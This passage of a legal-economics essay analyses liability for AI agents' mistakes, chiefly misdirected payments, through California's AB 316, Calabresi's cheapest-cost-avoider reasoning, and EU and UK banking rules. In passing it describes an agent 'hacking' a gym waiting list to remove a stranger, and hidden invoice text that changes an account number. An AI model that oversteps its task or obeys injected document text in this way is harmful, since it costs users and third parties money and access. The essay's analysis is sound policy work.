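Courts will still have to separate two similar arguments. A company can no longer argue that the agent decided by itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would do this. It can turn much of the first argument into the second by calling an expert to testify that language models are unpredictable. A strict judge would ask whether the general kind of mistake was foreseeable, and sending money to the wrong payee plainly is. A lenient judge might ask whether the exact mistake was foreseeable,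 which would leave the law with little effect.

AB 316 applies to users as well as companies. If a Californian's agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list and the stranger sued, the user could not argue in defense that the agent had acted on its own. The user could still argue that an ordinary person asking for a gym booking would never expect hacking, and that the provider was more at fault.

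### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi offered a general way to choose between these parties in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the sum of two costs:

total cost = cost of precautions + cost of the accidents that still happen

The law can reduce the combined cost of accidents and precautions by placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can lower that total most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precautions that are worth their price and skip the others. Learned Hand's negligence test requires a judge to decide whether a particular precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that a court need only decide which party is best placed to make that comparison and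 act on it.

Suppose a million people use an agent for payments, and each year one in a thousand loses $1,000 to a wrong payee, a total of $1 million. Users could check every payment against their records, which would take each of them an hour a year, worth $30. The provider could match payees to users' instructions, and the bank could match names to account numbers.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Losses that remain | Total |
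|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Every user | $30,000,000 | $500,000 | $30,500,000 |
| The provider | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| The bank | $400,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 |
| The provider and the bank | $600,000 | $120,000 | $720,000 |

The bank would prevent more losses than the provider, but prevention by the provider gives the lowest total cost. If users bear the loss, they will sensibly do nothing, because an hour of checking saves the average user only 50 cents, and the full $1 million will be lost. If the provider bears it, the provider will spend $200,000 to save $600,000.

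The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining were free, the parties could reach the cheapest arrangement under any liability rule. Here, each user would pay the provider 20 cents for the payee check. In practice, users do not know the error rate and cannot negotiate the terms, so the liability rule affects the outcome.

The cheapest preventer also differs from one kind of failure to another.

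| What goes wrong | Who can probably prevent it most cheaply | How |
|---|---|---|
| The user names the wrong payee | User | Only the user knows whom they meant |
| The agent misreads a clear instruction | Provider | It can test the agent and compare the payment with the request |
| A clinic's agent states the wrong cancellation rule | Deployer | The clinic knows its own rules and can check the agent's answers |
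| The payee's name does not match the account | Bank | Only banks hold both pieces of information |
| An agent keeps paying after the customer has told the bank to stop | Bank | It can close the agent's access |
| Hidden text in an invoice changes the account number | Provider, with help from the bank | The provider can separate instructions from documents, and the bank can hold a first payment to a new account |

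By this standard, *Moffatt* was rightly decided, since Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot once for everybody. The EU directive also makes the right party liable for injuries in most cases. The US banks' terms are harder to defend. The banks have a good argument that they should not pay when an agent misreads an instruction, but that argument supports charging the provider, whereas their terms leave the loss with the customer.

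Some governments already require banks to act on information that only the banks have. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that a payee's name matches the account before a transfer and warn the customer if it does not. When an AI agent makes the transfer, the warning helps only if the agent passes it on. A British rule from October 2024 goes further and makes banks refund most consumers tricked by fraudsters into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The rule does not cover honest mistakes, and because regulators wrote it for deceived people, it is unclear whether it protects someone whose agent was deceived.

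### Objections to making companies pay

Providers object that they cannot foresee every use of a general agent. A customer might use a calendar assistant to time their heart medicine, for example. A chain of agents makes this worse. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, warns that a flaw in one agent can spread to others and make the source of the error hard to find.

But a provider can pay for accidents on average without foreseeing each one. In the payments example, full liability would cost the provider $600,000 a year including the payee check, or 60 cents per user, which it could add to the price. The objection is stronger for rare and very large losses, which a company cannot estimate in advance. The EU directive partly allows for this objection by judging safety against reasonably foreseeable use. Providers may also respond by forbidding their agents to handle medicines,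 which would protect the providers but leave patients like Marta to track their own tablets.

Users may also grow careless if somebody else always pays. A ten-second check takes about 8 cents' worth of the user's time. If one payment in 200 would go wrong and cost $1,000, and the user would catch 60% of these errors, each check saves $3 on average. A user who is certain of a full refund gains none of that. If the user must bear the first $50 of any loss, the check is worth 15 cents to them, which is still more than the value of their time. A small share of the loss can therefore be enough to keep users checking, and the British refund rule lets banks deduct up to £100 for this reason.

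The worry that compensation will make users careless is weaker for injuries, because people want to avoid a stroke even if they would be compensated for it. The worry also depends on attentive users catching mistakes. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. They had little to lose, but having more at stake may not help much when a confirmation screen hides the detail that matters.

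The most practical objection to strict liability comes from small developers, who may be unable to afford insurance. A serious stroke caused by an agent's error could lead to a claim of €2 million, and an insurer with no history of such claims may charge a five-person company more than it earns, or refuse to cover it. Large companies can pay claims from their own funds, so strict liability could leave the market to them. Under the EU directive's one concession, a manufacturer that uses a small firm's software in its product can agree not to recover the cost of claims from that firm. The concession does not help small firms that sell their own agents directly.

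But excusing small firms altogether would leave them with too little reason to prevent large injuries. Suppose a developer with €100,000 in assets could remove a 1% chance of a €2 million injury. The precaution is worth up to €20,000 to society but only €1,000 to the developer, which can lose no more than its €100,000. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, because an insurer that must pay the full claim has reason to demand the precaution or charge more without it. Utah's insurance rule for its medical trials falls short of this because it would let a company with €100,000 insure itself.
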